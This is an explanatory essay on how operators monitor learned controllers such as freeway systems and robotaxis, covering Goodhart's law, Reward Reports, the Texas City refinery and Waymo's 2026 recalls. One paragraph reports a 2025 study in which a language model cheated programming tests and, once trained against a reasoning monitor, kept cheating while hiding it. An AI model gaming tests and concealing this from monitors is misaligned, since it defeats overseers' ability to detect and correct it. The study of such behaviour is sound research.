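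The triggers in the diesel example include a new kind of vehicle at the exit, a change in the mix of automated cars, a new city ordinance and a large turnover of staff in the public works departments. Staff turnover is a sensible trigger because new staff may not know why a metric exists. If an oversight metric shifts significantly, Caltrans should record the size of the shift, the version that was running and the likely cause. It should also propose an alternative if it can, which may be an earlier version.

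The template also suggests naming a group that can demand an audit. The group should be one that would notice the harm and does not profit from the controller, such as a fire department. It needs access to the readings and a deadline for the operator's answer. For example, the operator might have to share the data within five working days, meet within twenty, and give written reasons if it decides to change nothing. The diesel example is weaker here because regular meetings require all three agencies, so any one of them could delay a review by staying away.

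There is little evidence that anyone has used the Reward Reports template to run a live system. Gilbert and colleagues wrote reports on two systems with real users. For MovieLens, a film recommendation site that the University of Minnesota opened in 1997, they reconstructed the changelog from a published history, so it did not guide any of the decisions it records. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, they combined Meta's existing documents with answers from the chatbot's designers. Their project website names no operator that maintains a Reward Report, and Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* only introduces the idea to students. Companies may keep similar records privately.

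### Why metrics decay

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart's law*, as people now usually state it, is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Staff can improve a metric without improving the outcome it is meant to track, even when they are honest. California requires robotaxi companies to answer their emergency line within 30 seconds. A company could meet that target by having someone pick up at once and put the dispatcher on hold, while the fire crew still waits for someone to move the car. The time until the car moves is harder to improve without helping the crew.

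A metric can also mislead when engineers merely use it to choose between versions. Suppose they test ten equally good versions of a controller, each of which would average 20 hard stops per test. Chance alone will spread the counts, and the lowest will be about 13. If the engineers release that version, they will think they have cut hard stops by a third, but the count will return to about 20 in service. They can avoid this mistake by testing the chosen version again on fresh data.

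Metric definitions also change over time. MovieLens users could rate films only in whole stars until February 2003, when the site introduced half stars. An analyst who didn't know about the change could mistake its effect on the ratings for a change in taste. Recording the change in the changelog prevents that mistake. An operator that has to change a definition should also calculate the metric both ways for a few months, so that it can compare the old readings with the new ones.

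Finally, an operator may move the controller to places where the old thresholds are of little use. California's Public Utilities Commission counts a robotaxi as stopped after two minutes, which is reasonable on a quiet street. On a freeway, a car stopped in a live lane for 20 seconds is already in serious danger. Freeways also have hazards that metrics designed for city streets may not cover. In 2026, some of Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. An operator should review every threshold before deploying the controller in a new setting.

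### The Texas City refinery

A metric can also be accurate and stable but measure the wrong hazard. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The refinery's personal injury rate had been low for the industry. But that rate mostly reflected common workplace accidents, such as falls, which have little to do with the level of liquid in a tower. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (US Chemical Safety Board, 2007) found a much more relevant sign in the tower's start-ups. Most of the 17 since April 2000 had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels, and managers had not investigated them as near misses. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken improving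 injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

The analogy with robotaxis is limited. Minor and fatal car crashes often begin in the same way, such as when a driver misjudges a gap, so Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is better evidence about the risk of deaths than BP's injury rate was about the risk of explosions. BP's engineers also knew that overfilling a tower was dangerous and had instruments to measure the level, while the operator of a learned controller may not know what to measure. The analogy works best for harms whose causes differ from those of ordinary crashes, such as blocking an ambulance or failures from a rare software fault that every car in a fleet shares.

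### Should an oversight metric become part of the reward?

Once an operator has found a side effect and can measure it, engineers may want to penalize it in the reward. The best reason to do so is that training otherwise doesn't favor policies that avoid the harm. If Caltrans tracks diverted trucks without including the count in the reward, officials can see the diversions, but each retraining may produce another policy that causes them.

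Adding the metric works only if the penalty is large enough. In the earlier calculation for the diesel example, the reward rose from 19.96 to 24 when the trucks left. Suppose the engineers subtract a penalty for each truck diverted per hour:

$$r' = r - \beta D$$

If the controller diverts 45 trucks an hour, $D$ is 45. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty is 2.25, so the controller still gains about 1.8 by diverting them. The penalty outweighs the gain only if $\beta$ exceeds 4.04/45, or about 0.09. The engineers could instead cap the number of diverted trucks, but then someone has to choose the cap. In either case, the simulator must include the residential streets and drivers who change their routes, or training can't connect the controller's actions with the penalty or the cap.

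The objection to adding the metric to the reward is that it stops being an independent check. If the reward includes truck counts from five streets, training favours any policy that lowers those counts, including one that moves the trucks to a sixth street. Officials could therefore no longer tell from a drop in the counts whether the harm had decreased.

MovieLens provides a mild example of a measure that changes meaning. In 2014, the site began ranking films by a score that gave 90% of the weight to the user's predicted rating and 10% to how many ratings the film had received in the past ten days. The designers had evidence that this made users more satisfied. But a film that ranks higher is likely to get more ratings, which can keep it near the top. The number of recent ratings is therefore a poorer measure of what people would have chosen without the site's help.

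An experiment on language models shows more directly that training against a monitor can remove the warning signs of a behaviour and leave the behaviour itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks, and it passed some of them by cheating the tests. A second model read its written reasoning and flagged signs of cheating. When the researchers added a penalty for flagged reasoning and trained the model for long enough, it still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed this. A freeway controller doesn't write out its reasoning, so the result does not transfer directly.

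A common compromise is to include one indicator in the reward and keep a second, separately measured one outside it. For example, the reward could use the truck counts while the city surveys residents about noise. If the counts fall by 80% but just as many residents say that trucks wake them, the controller has probably moved the trucks onto streets without counters.

This compromise weakens as the second indicator gradually becomes a target too. Engineers who reject a version because of a bad survey and try another are selecting for good surveys, though more slowly than training would. Both indicators may also miss the same places, such as a street with neither a counter nor a surveyed household. The city can keep the indicators useful for longer by moving its counters, keeping their locations secret and giving the engineers only a pass or fail result a few times a year. But engineers who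 know only that a version failed will find it harder to fix the problem.

On balance, operators should penalize a harm in the reward when they understand its cause and can measure it well, but only after a second indicator of the harm has run long enough to establish a baseline. If they have only one way to measure the harm, they should usually keep that metric out of the reward and fix the controller another way, such as with a hand-written rule.

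### Learning from an incident

After an incident, engineers naturally look for the fault in the controller. The operator should also ask why its metrics gave no useful warning:

1. Identify the existing metric that should have moved before the incident. If there isn't one, add it.
2. Check what that metric did. If it moved and nobody responded, the problem lies in the threshold, the owner or the required action.
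3. If it didn't move, find out why. The data may have been missing, the definition may have excluded the event, or a large total may have hidden it.
4. Choose a repair and calculate the revised metric on past data. This shows whether it would have given a warning in time and how many false alarms it would have raised.
5. Record the decision in the changelog, with a date for checking whether the repair worked.

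| Finding | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No metric covered the harm | Add one | Trucks on residential streets |
| An average hid the harm | Split it | Failures to yield to sirens, by direction of approach |
| The metric moved but stayed within its limit | Change the threshold | A shorter permitted stop on freeways |
| The metric no longer predicts harm | Retire it | A hard-braking alarm that a software update has made unreliable |

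With enough adjustment, engineers can find a metric that would have predicted almost any single incident, so in the fourth step they should prefer one that also makes sense for incidents that haven't happened. A company should need the agreement of someone outside it to retire a metric, because it could otherwise use the procedure to drop an embarrassing one.

### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is a good case for this procedure because the company had already responded to one set of incidents when the next occurred. The chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed and amended on 2 July.

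On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone. Five more such events occurred on 19 April. The next day, the company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing all six and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the following day, and on 8 June the company's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 driving systems.

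SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that the mishaps had caused no death or injury, so a count of injuries would have given no warning. Tracking hard braking would also have missed the problem if the cars drove through the construction zones at speed. The problem should have appeared in the share of encounters with construction zones in which a car entered a closed lane. The number of entries rose in April and Waymo responded, so the main question is why that response did not prevent the events in May.

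One likely reason is that the first fix was too narrow. In Phoenix the cars failed to recognise closure signs on ramps, but in the Bay Area they drove between cones beside an open lane. Waymo attributes the May events partly to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A count of missed ramp signs could therefore have stayed at zero while the cars drove through cones. The operator should count every entry into a closed lane and split the total by how the road crew marked the closure.

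The threshold may also need changing. Nine days passed between the first event in Phoenix and the committee's first meeting about it. If a single entry at speed had been an update trigger, a review could have started before the other five entries. This rule would be reasonable because other cars in the fleet could repeat the mistake at the same closure.

The operator also needs a test of whether the repair worked. By the rule of three, 300 encounters with construction zones without an entry would still be compatible with a true entry rate of 1%, and lowering the upper bound to 0.1% would take 3,000. The operator could count encounters by comparing its cars' routes with the road authority's list of closures, because a car that fails to detect a construction zone won't log it.

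Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. In the first version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described the remedy only in general terms. In the amended version, it wrote that the cars should recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down when they may be inside one. Neither version gives the rate at which cars entered these zones before or after the change, so outsiders can't judge from the filings how well the remedy works. Waymo reported resuming some freeway driving on 25 June, but SFist reported that the public service returned on 30 July, starting in Phoenix.

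### The flooding recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the flood swept it into a creek. A metric for how often the cars detected floodwater would have counted this as a success, so the operator also needs to measure what the cars do after detecting it.

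The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, but had no final remedy when it filed the report in May. NHTSA (2026) noted the lack of a final remedy in its acknowledgement and required an amended report.

The temporary fix depended partly on knowing where floods were likely. On 20 May, heavy rain flooded streets in Atlanta. Waymo used weather alerts among other inputs, but it told AJC (2026), the city's newspaper, that the flooding began before the official advisory. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* reports that Waymo paused service in five cities. Atlanta's pause lasted a week, according to a later AJC (2026) report.

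The count of affected cars also depended on how "affected" was defined. Waymo told AJC that only one car in Atlanta had needed recovery, while "a handful" were temporarily delayed. One of the newspaper's journalists was in a Waymo that got stuck in water three times, and company staff had to reverse it out twice. Her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. Waymo said her car did not need a tow, so a count of towed vehicles would omit it. A better metric would count every car that entered water too deep to cross, however it got out.

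### Legal duties to keep monitoring

In both recalls, Waymo itself decided when the evidence amounted to a defect. Several governments have passed or proposed rules that would legally require monitoring after launch, but the main new ones are not yet fully in effect.

| Rule | Who monitors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company that provides a high-risk system | In force, but the high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
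| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The government, with data from companies | Passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| UN regulation on automated driving | The manufacturer, which reports to the approval authority | Vote scheduled for June 2026; could not take effect before about early 2027 |
| US behavioural standards | Not yet decided | Planned; public comment comes first |

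The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to write a *post-market monitoring plan* and collect data on each system's performance throughout its life. The plan must let the provider check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

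The listed uses include safety components in the management of road traffic, so a learned system that sets freeway speed limits could need a plan. A robotaxi generally would not need one, because the act leaves vehicles to separate approval rules, which require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to report on safety in service. An ordinary office cooling controller would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

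The UK's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to compare this with published safety principles. Those principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stronger check than leaving a company to monitor itself, if the government gets good data. As of June 2025, the government planned to bring in the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

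The UN's regulation for automated lane keeping requires manufacturers to monitor safety-related incidents after sale. A broader draft regulation for automated driving systems would require manufacturers to run a safety management system, make a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. The UN's forum on vehicle rules scheduled a vote on the draft for June 2026. If adopted, it would take at least six months to come into force and would bind only the countries that apply it. The United States does not use this approval system.

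The American plan focuses on how a vehicle behaves in tests. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them, and to finish the rules before the end of President Trump's term. Morrison, the agency's head, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Clear tests are easier to enforce than a general duty to be safe, but developers can tune their software to pass a known test. Regulators would still need data from ordinary driving to find out whether cars that pass also behave well on the road.

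Some of that data may come from other proposals. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, describes a three-year, $5 million partnership between NHTSA and an industry standards body, meant to support a national performance standard. The agency has also opened its guidance on automated vehicles, last updated in 2017, to public comment. On 22 July 2026, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would require NHTSA to set minimum standards within two years for how automated vehicles support emergency crews. At the end of July, the partnership had not produced a standard, and Duffy's request and Mullin's bill were still proposals.

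Until such rules take effect, US regulators rely mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls. A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days. The deadline starts only after that decision, so it does not ensure that the company was measuring the right things beforehand.
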